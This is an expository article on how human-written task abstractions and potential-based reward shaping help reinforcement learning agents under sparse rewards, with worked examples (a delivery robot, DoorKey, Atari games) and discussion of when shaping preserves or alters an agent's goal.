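# Human-written abstractions as a source of preferences in reinforcement learning under sparse rewards

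## Sparse rewards and the abstractions experts write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many tasks the natural choice is a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere and positive only when the agent completes the task. A sparse reward is easy to write because it only needs a test for success, but an agent learns very little from it before its first success.

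One remedy for sparse rewards is for a person who knows the task to write a task abstraction, a simplified description that keeps only some features of the environment. Researchers mostly use these descriptions to speed up learning. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) also present them as a way for people to encode preferences that the sparse reward does not capture. A preference here is a ranking of different ways to do the task, all of which may succeed.

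### The formal setting

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, the rewards R, a transition distribution p(s′|s, a) and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The transition distribution gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy, written π, assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

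G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The first reward is not discounted, so a reward of 1 on the tenth step contributes γ⁹ to the return. The value function v_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

In this notation, a sparse reward is R = 1 if the new state is a goal state and R = 0 otherwise. If the episode ends at the goal, a successful run of T steps has a return of γ^(T−1) and a failed run has a return of 0, so the return depends only on whether and when the run reaches the goal.

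### Why random exploration fails

A common test case is DoorKey, one of the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle (which opens doors), and two that do nothing useful here. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for success and 0 for failure. It receives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

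An untrained agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it starts by acting more or less at random. Theorists study the worst case with a "combination lock". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version with a chain of H states, where one action moves the agent along the chain, the other ends the attempt, and only reaching the end gives a reward. An agent that picks between the two actions at random succeeds with probability 2^(−H), which is one in 1,024 for a chain of 10 steps, about one in a million for 20, and about one in 10³⁰ for 100.

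The same multiplication occurs in real tasks, in a milder form. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must collect a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of doing so as the product of the chances of five moves: getting down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jumping over a skull, and climbing a third ladder. Each move may be quite likely on its own, but uniformly random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

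The failed attempts also teach the agent nothing. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, α is a step size and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If every estimate starts at zero and the reward is zero, the bracket is zero too. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) draws the consequence for a combination lock: all the estimates stay at zero until the agent has once hit on the entire correct sequence.

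DoorKey is more forgiving than a combination lock, because a wrong turn wastes a step but doesn't end the attempt, and many sequences reach the goal. How much this helps depends on the task. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse agents that follow their current best guess but take a random action with probability ε. With A actions and episodes of H steps, their worst-case bound on the number of episodes grows as (A/ε)^H. The bound is far smaller when the dynamics or the rewards are favourable, which is consistent with how well such simple exploration works on many practical problems.

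Enlarging the grid is enough to move DoorKey from the easy class to the hard one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on DoorKey for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. On the sparse reward alone, the agents succeeded in 99.8% of their final attempts on a 5×5 grid and in 2.3% on an 8×8 grid. A generic bonus for reaching unfamiliar states did not help on the larger grid. In a separate sweep of three bonus strengths, the success rate was at most 0.9% at each. When a person wrote bonuses for the intermediate steps, the success rate was 100%. The algorithm was therefore capable of learning the task, but lacked information that a person could supply in a few lines. Longer tasks increase the need for this information. In the continuous version of DoorKey that Jewett and Saisubramanian use, the agent must travel hundreds of steps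 with no intermediate reward, and the key and door start in random places.

### What a sparse reward leaves out

Exploration is the familiar difficulty with sparse rewards. There is another, which remains even if the agent learns perfectly.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before then, with γ = 0.99. It can take a 10-step route across a wet floor or a 12-step route along a dry corridor. The first has a return of 0.99⁹ = 0.9135 and the second a return of 0.99¹¹ = 0.8953. The owner prefers the corridor, perhaps because the robot leaves tracks when it crosses the wet floor, but the optimal policy under this reward is to cross it.

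Changing the discount factor does not help, because the shorter route has the higher return for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and the two routes tie at γ = 1. The DoorKey formula also favors the shorter route. With a limit of 100 steps, it would give a reward of 0.910 for the wet floor and 0.892 for the corridor. A sparse reward of this kind ranks ways of succeeding by length, and here that ranking is the reverse of the owner's, so better training only makes the robot more reliable at finding the route that the owner dislikes.

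The returns differ by only 0.0182, and a modest penalty for wet floors would reverse the difference. In a two-route example, the owner could add that penalty to the reward. This is harder in a whole building, because the robot's states are positions and sensor readings, while its owner thinks in terms of rooms, doors and hazards. Illanes, Yan and colleagues observe in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that experts who design rewards or sketch policies already have a working model of the environment in mind. These experts must repeat most of their work for each new task, so the paper proposes writing the model down.

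### From the ground environment to an abstract model

The ground environment is the full environment in which the agent acts. A state mapping φ assigns each ground state to an abstract state, usually with many ground states sharing the same one. An example in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps only the agent's y coordinate, so all positions at the same height become one abstract state. An abstract model adds actions, transitions and rewards to these abstract states, and is small enough to solve by planning.

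There are two ways to obtain the abstract rewards, and they differ in whether a preference can get in. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) derives them from the ground environment. The reward of an abstract state z is a weighted average over the ground states that φ sends to it:

R_A(z, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summed over all s with φ(s) = z,

where the weights w(s) within each abstract state add up to 1. The transitions are averages of the same kind. If the ground reward is sparse, these averages contain only the sparse reward in blurred form. A dislike of wet floors was not in the original numbers, and averaging cannot put it there.

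The other way is for the expert to write the abstract rewards directly. Jewett and Saisubramanian assume an abstract model with its own states, large-scale actions such as "pick up key", a transition function T and a reward function R_H that encourages the behaviour the expert wants. The value of an abstract state is then

V*(z) = max over a of [R_H(z, a) + V*(T(z, a))],

which an ordinary shortest-path search can compute. Here the expert is free to make the wet floor expensive, whatever the ground reward may be.

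How the agent uses the abstraction also matters. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, the policy takes only φ(s) as input, so it must behave identically in all the ground states that φ merges. The best such policy may be worse than the true optimum, and the difference is the abstraction's "value loss". In Jewett and Saisubramanian's method, the policy still takes the full ground state as input and also receives guidance from the abstract model. If the expert forgot to draw a distinction, it is missing from the guidance, but the agent can still observe it.

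### The forms an abstraction can take

Experts can write an abstraction in several notations. The table gives five, each with a line that could express the robot owner's wish.

| Form | What the expert writes | A line for the delivery robot | Where the preference sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State grouping | Which ground states count as the same | "Facing a wet floor" is a state of its own | In the distinctions that the grouping keeps |
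| Abstract model with costs | Abstract states, large-scale actions and the cost of each action | Crossing the wet floor costs 15, taking the corridor costs 12 | In the costs |
| Symbolic planning model | Actions with preconditions and effects | The list has an action "take corridor" and no action "cross wet floor" | In what the model leaves out |
| Automaton | Stages of the task and the facts that move the agent between them | Arrival counts only if the robot has already been in the corridor | In the required order |
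| Advice rule | The allowed actions for each kind of situation | Wet floor ahead → {turn left, turn right} | In the forbidden steps |

A state grouping is the weakest of these. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch, 2026) uses a logic programming language to define one with 757 abstract states for DoorKey and similar tasks. The first state covers every situation in which the agent is facing something dangerous. It takes precedence over the other 756, which record details such as the agent's orientation and the direction of the next object it needs. The agent therefore never uses the same estimates for facing danger as for facing empty floor. This lets it learn a different response to danger, but only if some reward makes that response better. The sparse reward is enough if the hazard ends the episode. Crossing a wet floor doesn't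 reduce the delivery robot's reward, so the robot would keep crossing it even with a separate "wet" state.

An abstraction can also prevent an expert from expressing a preference if it groups together states the expert wants to tell apart. Jewett and Saisubramanian wrote two abstractions for their tasks, one that divides the space into grid cells and another that reduces it to rooms, doors and a record of which objects the agent is near. If the wet floor and the dry corridor belonged to the same room, an expert using the second abstraction could not distinguish between them.

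Costs are more expressive because they show how much the expert cares. If the wet floor costs 15 and the corridor 12, a planner chooses the corridor. If a trolley blocks the way and the detour brings the cost to 16, it chooses the wet floor instead. The planning model in the table has no action for crossing the wet floor, so the same trolley leaves the robot with no plan. An owner might want either result, but the choice of notation determines which one occurs, and the expert may not have thought about it.

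In a symbolic planning model, the expert lists facts and describes each action by what must hold before it and what changes after it. The running example in Illanes and colleagues is an agent that delivers coffee and mail to an office. "Get coffee" has no precondition and makes "have coffee" true. "Deliver coffee" requires "have coffee", makes "delivered coffee" true and makes "have coffee" false. A planner can use these descriptions to produce a plan for any goal stated in the same facts, so the expert does not need to start again for each new task.

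The planner may put steps in an order that the task doesn't require. For the joint delivery, its plan is to get the coffee, get the mail, deliver the coffee and deliver the mail. Following this order makes the agent walk further than it needs to, because a different order suits the building's layout better. Illanes and colleagues therefore require only that the agent get each item before delivering it. They turn the relaxed plan into a nine-state automaton, in which each state records what the agent has done so far. The controller may choose only actions that advance the plan.

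If people in the office want their coffee before their mail, an expert can add the constraint "deliver coffee before deliver mail" to this order. This removes the two states in which the mail has arrived but the coffee has not, leaving seven. The new constraint has the same form as "get coffee before deliver coffee", although it describes what they prefer and the older one describes what is possible.

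Advice rules have the same ambiguity. The rules that Bankosegger and colleagues use have the form State → {Action 1, …, Action n}, and the agent may take only the actions listed for its current state. In their DoorKey abstraction, the agent may use "pick up" only when a key is directly in front of it, because elsewhere the action would have no effect. A rule that omitted "move forward" in front of a wet floor would have the same form, even though moving forward would work there.

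On DoorKey, the median success rate across all training episodes, taken over 20 repetitions, was 97% with the abstraction and 2% without it. Much of the improvement probably comes from a background program that computes a path through the key and the door and gives the agent the direction of the next object. The experiment is good evidence that an abstraction can convey how a task works, but it did not test whether an agent follows a preference that the reward omits.

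### Knowledge and preference

"The door needs a key" is domain knowledge, a fact about the environment that an agent could discover by trying the locked door without a key. "Keep off the wet floor" is a preference, which only the robot's owner can confirm or withdraw. The robot could cross the wet floor and reach its destination any number of times without finding evidence of what its owner wants.

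A single line of the expert's model can combine claims about the environment with a preference. For example, the expert might have set the cost of crossing the wet floor at 15 by counting 10 steps, adding 2 for the expected delay from slipping, and adding 3 because the owner dislikes tracks on the floor. The first two figures are claims about the environment and the last is a preference, but the model contains only their sum. If the robot then finds that it never slips, it should subtract 2. That leaves a cost of 13, so the corridor, at 12, is still the lower-cost route. If the robot instead re-estimated the whole cost from its own experience of the crossing, it would get 10, which removes the owner's preference as well as the expert's mistake.

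There are good reasons to let an agent depart from what an expert wrote. Klissarov and colleagues note that human-defined structure can make learning much easier when it fits the environment but can hamper learning when it doesn't. Jewett and Saisubramanian found that their own abstractions got some details wrong, such as when an agent slipped through a door that the abstract model still counted as closed. They conclude that a good controller should tolerate such inaccuracies and even improve on the abstract plan. This is surely right when the abstraction expresses the expert's knowledge, but when it expresses a preference, what counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. The wet floor is better than the corridor if the sparse reward is the measure.

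Researchers can view what the expert has written in three ways. First, it may be advice, which can speed up learning but must not change the goal. Potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus computed from scores of states, leaves the goal unchanged under certain conditions. Second, it may be part of the task, so that a run that breaks the written requirements does not count as a success. A reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress and gives rewards accordingly, can implement this. Third, it may be an incomplete account of what the expert knows and wants, which the agent's experience and further questions to the expert could give reason to revise.

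## Abstraction as advice that leaves the goal unchanged

On the first view, the environment's reward defines the task, and the expert's abstraction is only advice about how to do it. The argument for this view is that a sparse reward is a test for success, which its designer can check against a handful of outcomes, while an abstraction is a collection of guesses about rooms, doors and the effort actions take. The expert makes these guesses before the agent has taken a step, and deliberately leaves out most of the environment. If the abstraction is only advice, a wrong guess slows training but the agent can outgrow it, whereas requiring the agent to satisfy the abstraction as well as the reward would make every wrong guess a lasting defect in its behaviour.

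An extra reward meant as advice can change the agent's goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a bonus for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. A bonus given only once prevents this, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the expert, as a hint, gives the delivery robot a single bonus of 0.05 for passing the reception desk on the fifth step of a 14-step route. That route now has a return of 0.9255, compared with 0.9135 for the 10-step route, so the hint has changed the goal.

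### The telescoping sum

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The expert gives each state a score Φ(s), known as its potential. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a much higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. To see the effect on the return, add up the bonuses along a run of three steps, discounting each one in the usual way:

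[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on its actions.

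Shaping therefore subtracts the same number from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change. The same argument applies from any state onwards, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the best action in each state is the same as before. The agent no longer gains by riding in circles, although single steps around the circle may still earn positive bonuses. An expert's preferences cancel along with the expert's mistakes, so a preference for the dry corridor that appears only in Φ does not affect which policies are optimal.

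Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other bonus on transitions is safe for every environment, apart from adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know something about that environment to be sure.

### The potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) showed what the bonus does inside a learning algorithm. Take two Q-learning agents that go through the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and starts with Q(s, a) = 0 everywhere. The other receives only the ordinary reward, but starts with Q′(s, a) = Φ(s). After a step with reward r, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

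r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can move inside the maximum:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

If Q′ = Q + Φ before the step, both agents make the same correction, so Q′ = Q + Φ after the step too. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Both agents therefore rank the actions identically, and they behave identically if they take the highest-ranked action, with or without a fixed chance of taking a random one instead. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

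This result shows that the expert's potential is literally advice, since it serves as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value and experience overwrites it. The result also explains why shaping helps when reward is sparse. On a combination lock, an ordinary Q-learner's table contains only zeros until its first success, whereas an agent initialized with the potential can act on differences between states from the start.

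Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimates. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for these methods, shaping is equivalent to subtracting Φ(s) from the measured return as a baseline. A baseline makes the estimated direction of improvement less noisy but does not alter its average. In this idealised setting, a good potential therefore helps the agent learn from the sparse reward without giving it another goal.

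### Solving the abstract model to obtain Φ

The theorem allows any bounded Φ, but some choices are much more useful than others. The ideal is the task's own optimal value function V*. In a deterministic environment, every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent could find the best action by looking a single step ahead. Nobody has V* before training, of course. An expert can instead write a simpler version of the task, solve that, and use its values:

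Φ(s) = V̄*(φ(s)),

where φ is the state mapping and V̄* is the optimal value function of the abstract model. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, proposed this construction for abstract models that a person supplies. They cite Grześ and Kudenko (2008) among earlier researchers who studied how to learn an abstraction instead. Canonaco and colleagues, who adopted the construction, argue that people find it far easier to describe a simpler task than to invent a sensible number for every state.

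Suppose an agent must reach a goal in a building with several rooms. The abstract model has one state per room, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.9, and moves between neighbouring rooms that succeed 90% of the time. Its solution assigns a value of 0.99 to a room next to the goal, 0.88 to a room one move further away and 0.78 to the next. Every position in a room receives that room's value as its potential. If the ground environment uses γ = 0.98, walking from the second room into the first gives a shaping reward of 0.98 × 0.99 − 0.88, or about +0.09. A step that stays inside the second room gives about −0.02. The agent therefore gets useful feedback at each door, long before it reaches the goal, but the abstraction does not help it find the door.

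Cipollone and colleagues tested the method on grids with four and eight rooms. Ordinary Q-learning worked with four rooms but did not converge in reasonable time with eight, while the agent with the abstraction reliably reached the optimum. They then added errors to the eight-room abstract model, giving one version a false passage to the goal and another a second false passage as well. Larger errors slowed learning more, but the agent still converged, and even the worst model was more useful than none. The same approach sped up learning for a simulated robot with continuous position and speed, which had to visit two rooms in a set order and interact with anyone it found inside.

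They also derived a bound on how much value an agent would lose by following the optimal policy of the shaped task:

loss ≤ 2N(ε + γν) / (1 − γ)².

Here N is the number of abstract states, ε measures how differently the shaped and true optimal policies move between abstract states, and ν measures how much the true value varies among the ground states where the agent can enter an abstract state from a given neighbour. The bound shows what makes an abstraction good, but it is too loose to prove that a particular abstraction is good. With eight abstract states and γ = 0.98, the factor multiplying (ε + γν) is 40,000, although the loss in a task with a single reward of 1 cannot exceed 1.

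### Freeway, Q*Bert and Venture

Canonaco and colleagues applied the construction to three Atari games of increasing difficulty. For each, they wrote a simplified game by removing enemies or whole parts of the play, solved it by value iteration, and used the result as Φ. The learner was a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The network was fully connected and took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. They compared this learner against the same learner without shaping and against a convolutional network that learned from screen images, over 10 runs of up to 50 million steps each.

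| Game | What the abstract model keeps | What it drops | Abstract states | Result with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | The player's height on the screen and one crossing of the road | The cars | 177 | Faster than without shaping, but below the convolutional network at the end |
| Q*Bert | The player's position and the colour of 21 tiles | The enemies | 1,172,830 | Level with the convolutional network after about a quarter of the steps, and the best final average |
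| Venture | The player's position in the main hall and which rooms are finished | The hall's monsters and everything inside the rooms | 106,929 | Best of the three by a wide margin |

The gain was largest in Venture, where the player must find a room and collect its treasure before scoring anything. Points are easy to score in Freeway, and the fully connected network reached over 85% of the convolutional network's performance there without any help. The authors wanted to include the cars in the Freeway model, but they could not work out what happens when a car hits the player, either from playing the game or from reading its assembly code.

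The researchers gave no shaping rewards inside Venture's treasure rooms. The shortest way to the treasure and back depends on where the monsters are, so a model without monsters would produce routes that get the player killed. The agent had to learn on its own to kill the monsters, take the treasure and leave. Bad advice about these rooms would in theory have left the optimal policy unchanged, but it would have used up training time, and the researchers judged that no advice was better.

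These experiments are good evidence that an expert's abstraction can speed up learning, but they do not cleanly test the form of shaping that is guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. In Q*Bert, a move that is optimal in the abstract model has a bonus of exactly zero, and the authors raised it to 0.1. They had divided the game's own rewards by 500, so colouring a tile was worth 0.05, half the added bonus. In Venture, they set the bonus to zero when the player stood still or left the hall. Either change stops the sum of bonuses from telescoping, and the authors acknowledge that such changes may introduce bias. The Q*Bert method also translated the colours of every level into one scheme. In a separate comparison, shaping and colour translation each improved on the basic learner, and the combination did best.

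### What a bad potential costs

The theorem concerns the best policy in the shaped task, not the time an agent needs to find it. A bad potential can increase this time without limit.

Suppose an expert gives a storeroom a potential of 10, when the correct potential of the hallway outside is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, leaving the storeroom earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 10 = −9.11, while waiting in it earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step. Waiting forever adds up to −10, so leaving is still optimal, as the theorem requires. But a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 learns this slowly. Even with the right estimate for leaving, it must wait about 2,417 times before its estimate for waiting falls below −9.11. If the expert had written 1,000 instead of 10, it would have to wait about 7,020 times, and this number grows without limit as the error grows. Random actions would get the agent out of the storeroom sooner,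 but it would keep preferring to go back.

Even a potential that ranks the states correctly can mislead an agent if its offset is wrong. Suppose Φ = −10 in the agent's current state, again with γ = 0.99. Standing still then earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = +0.1 per step, and a small step backwards, to a state with Φ = −10.05, earns about +0.05. Over an infinite run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same constant for every policy, but a new agent sees only that standing still is rewarded. Positive potentials can have the opposite effect. At Φ = 10, the agent is penalised for any improvement in Φ smaller than about 0.1.

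Adding a constant to Φ does not change how it ranks states, and here adding 10 would reduce the payment for standing still to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the right constant in general. They replace Φ with

Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

Q₀ is the agent's initial estimate for every action, and r is the ordinary reward per step. The shift changes the reward of each step by b, except steps that end the episode. With this b, the potential alone determines whether an action's first update raises or lowers its estimate.

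Experiments on a grid with a sparse reward covered three initial estimates and several values of b, the shift in the potential. For each initial estimate, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, although the shifts are equivalent in theory and the potential was a perfect guide in every case. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and the agent receives −1 per step, the predicted shift of b = 1 produced the best policies.

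The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode, because terminal states must keep a potential of zero. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the shift lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20, so ending the episode anywhere earns a bonus of about 20. In the grid experiments with this reward, some agents kept returning to a place where a time limit had once ended an episode and never learned to reach the goal.

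### When a time limit ends the episode

The telescoping proof assumes that the run continues forever, but training almost always uses episodes with a time limit. When an episode stops after T steps, the return still includes the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on the agent's final state.

This can matter a lot. In an example without discounting, the goal has a potential of 0 and a reward of 1, and policies A and B start in the same state, so −Φ(s₀) affects them equally and can be left out. Policy A reaches the goal in 50% of episodes, and its failures end in a state with potential 0. Policy B reaches the goal in 40%, and its failures end in a state with potential 0.5.

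- Policy A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50.
- Policy B scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The shaped reward reverses the sparse reward's ranking of A above B. An agent that maximises the shaped return will learn to finish close to the goal, as measured by the expert's model, instead of reaching it.

As a remedy, Grześ (2017) proposed treating the potential of the last state as zero, whatever that state is. The last step then removes all the potential that the agent has accumulated, so Policy B's failures are worth nothing and the scores return to 0.50 and 0.40. If the agent passes through the same state earlier in an episode, the state keeps its usual potential.

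Cipollone and colleagues decided against setting the last potential to zero because every episode that misses the goal would then have the same return, whether the agent came close or never left the first room. In their eight-room test, the agent learned noticeably faster when the last potential was kept. To recover the correct optimum, they run two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the ordinary rewards and produces the final policy. The second learner converges to the optimal policy if it uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions another policy chose, and if every action keeps some chance of being tried.

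Training two learners takes twice as much computation, and Canonaco and colleagues argue that tasks with a goal often need neither the second learner nor Grześ's rule. Their Theorem 4.1 states that shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within H steps. These policies all end at the goal, so the potential left in the return is always the goal's. On the eight-room task, their single shaped learner outperformed the two-learner method.

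The theorem does not cover policies A and B, because both sometimes fail. The proof extends the comparison to policies that need more than H steps, but it assumes that no state has a higher potential than the goal. Even under this assumption, B can still rank above A. With a goal potential of 1, policy A scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 and policy B scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10. The order is correct only if the goal's potential exceeds 2. An abstract model may also violate the assumption. Cipollone and colleagues give goal states a value of zero because there is no further reward to collect, which makes the goal the lowest point of the potential. The theorem therefore offers little protection early in training, when an agent fails most of the time.

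For tasks without a single goal, Canonaco and colleagues show that long enough episodes preserve the optimal policy. The required length is

H > log_γ [gap / (Φ_max + R_max / (1 − γ))],

where the gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. Take the gap of 0.0182 between the delivery robot's two routes, with γ = 0.99 and a maximum of 1 for both potentials and rewards. The formula then asks for episodes of at least 858 steps, for an errand that takes 10 or 12.

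### Shaping that depends on the action

Potentials score states, but some advice concerns actions, and some useful bonuses depend on the agent's whole history. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that bonuses outside the potential-based form can also leave the optimum unchanged. Its method, ADOPS, corrects an arbitrary bonus during training, using separate estimates of future ordinary reward and future bonus. If the bonus would make an action look good when the ordinary reward alone makes it worse than the current policy, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this, and it raises the bonus if a good action would otherwise look bad.

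This does not contradict the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved, because ADOPS uses the agent's own value estimates, which contain information about the particular environment. The proof of its guarantee assumes that these estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would give a clearly preferable one. The correction is therefore least reliable before the agent has found any reward, when advice matters most but the estimates are poor.

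Experiments on Montezuma's Revenge tested ADOPS with a bonus for unfamiliar screens rather than an expert's abstraction. An earlier method kept the optimal policy unchanged by subtracting the whole bonus at the end of the episode, but agents trained with it never scored a point. Because later rewards are discounted more, the final penalty has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus from the first step requires a penalty about 23,000 times as large. Another method fades the bonus to zero over training, and its performance dropped as the bonus disappeared. Three versions of ADOPS beat all the earlier optimum-preserving methods. One of them, which phases the correction in gradually, also did significantly better than the uncorrected bonus.

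### Potentials written by language and vision models

If errors in Φ cannot change the optimum, whoever writes Φ does not have to be an expert. Several papers from 2026 use a language model or a vision-language model to supply Φ. The appendix of one of them, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, repeats the 1999 proof for a sparse success bonus. The invariance theorem does not cover the rewards that language models wrote for Wang and colleagues, because those rewards did not have to be potential-based and could include, for example, penalties for stagnation.

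Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ask a person only for a short description of the goal. From each pair of images taken from the agent's experience, a small vision-language model picks the one closer to that goal. A second network learns a score that reproduces these choices, and the method maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 to obtain the potential Φ. The upper limit keeps the reward of 1 for success larger than the potential the agent loses when an episode ends at the goal.

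The model's choices were often wrong. Its accuracy on seven simulated robot-arm tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, where always picking the same side would score 49.5%. Shaping still improved on the sparse reward in all five tasks where accuracy was above chance, and slightly in the other two. In the button-pressing task, where accuracy was 59%, it outperformed a detailed human-designed reward. A rival method that adds the learned score directly to the reward learned worse policies in three of the five tasks, because the model's mistakes became part of the objective.

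A further experiment replaced the vision-language model with a program with an adjustable error rate. When labels were at least 60% accurate, the agent learned to open a door faster than with the sparse reward alone. When most labels were wrong, it learned more slowly at first than without shaping. It still learned to maximise the sparse reward even when every label was wrong, as the theorem predicts, because its own exploration was enough to find the open door despite advice to avoid it. On a task where unaided exploration almost never succeeds, the same advice could prevent the agent from ever succeeding during training.

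Because the network keeps learning, Φ changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this leaves the goal unchanged if each bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. Müller and Kudenko instead recompute the bonuses for stored experience, using the latest potential for both states. Bahrpeyma observes that the original theorem covers each recomputation, but that the agent then works on a succession of different learning problems. No theorem establishes how well a neural network learns under these changes.

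Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model split the task into subgoals and rate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) therefore depends on the subgoal g as well as the state s, as in goal-conditioned reward shaping. They checked invariance on a task with three states, where even potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward left the best policy unchanged. They also ran a pilot on a 6×6 DoorKey grid, but switched shaping off because it would have required about two calls to the language model per step. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether these ratings speed up learning, and they warn that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

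Their algorithm's bonuses also fail to cancel when the subgoal changes, because it computes each bonus as γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the old subgoal in both terms. Suppose the agent picks up the key, and the new state scores 1 for "pick up the key" and 0 for "open the door". The agent receives γ × 1 for arriving in that state. On the next step the subgoal is "open the door", so the algorithm subtracts 0 instead of 1. The agent keeps a bonus of γ for completing the subgoal, and such bonuses can change which policy is best. Scoring the new state under the new subgoal, with γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation.

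## Planning over an expert's abstraction to direct exploration

A shaping reward takes effect only after the agent has moved, but an expert's abstraction can also direct exploration. One method counts how often the agent has visited each abstract state and sends the agent towards those it has rarely visited. Another plans a route through the abstract states and gives the agent the next one as a subgoal. Much of the evidence on both methods comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

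### Counting visits to abstract states

When an environment has few states, an agent can explore by collecting a bonus of 1/√N for a state it has visited N times. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the agent moves on to less familiar places. This works poorly in Atari games, where the agent sees images and rarely sees exactly the same one twice. If a skull has moved a few pixels, the screen is a new state with a count of 1, even if the player is standing in the usual spot.

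Abstract states do recur. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2018) divides each of the game's 24 rooms into a 3×3 grid of sectors. Its abstract state consists of the player's sector, which of four keys the player has collected, which of six doors are unlocked, and how many keys the player is holding. Sectors, collected keys and unlocked doors allow at most 216 × 2⁴ × 2⁶ = 221,184 combinations, many of them impossible, such as six unlocked doors with no keys collected. The mapping ignores sector changes while the player is falling, so a fatal drop does not count as reaching a new sector.

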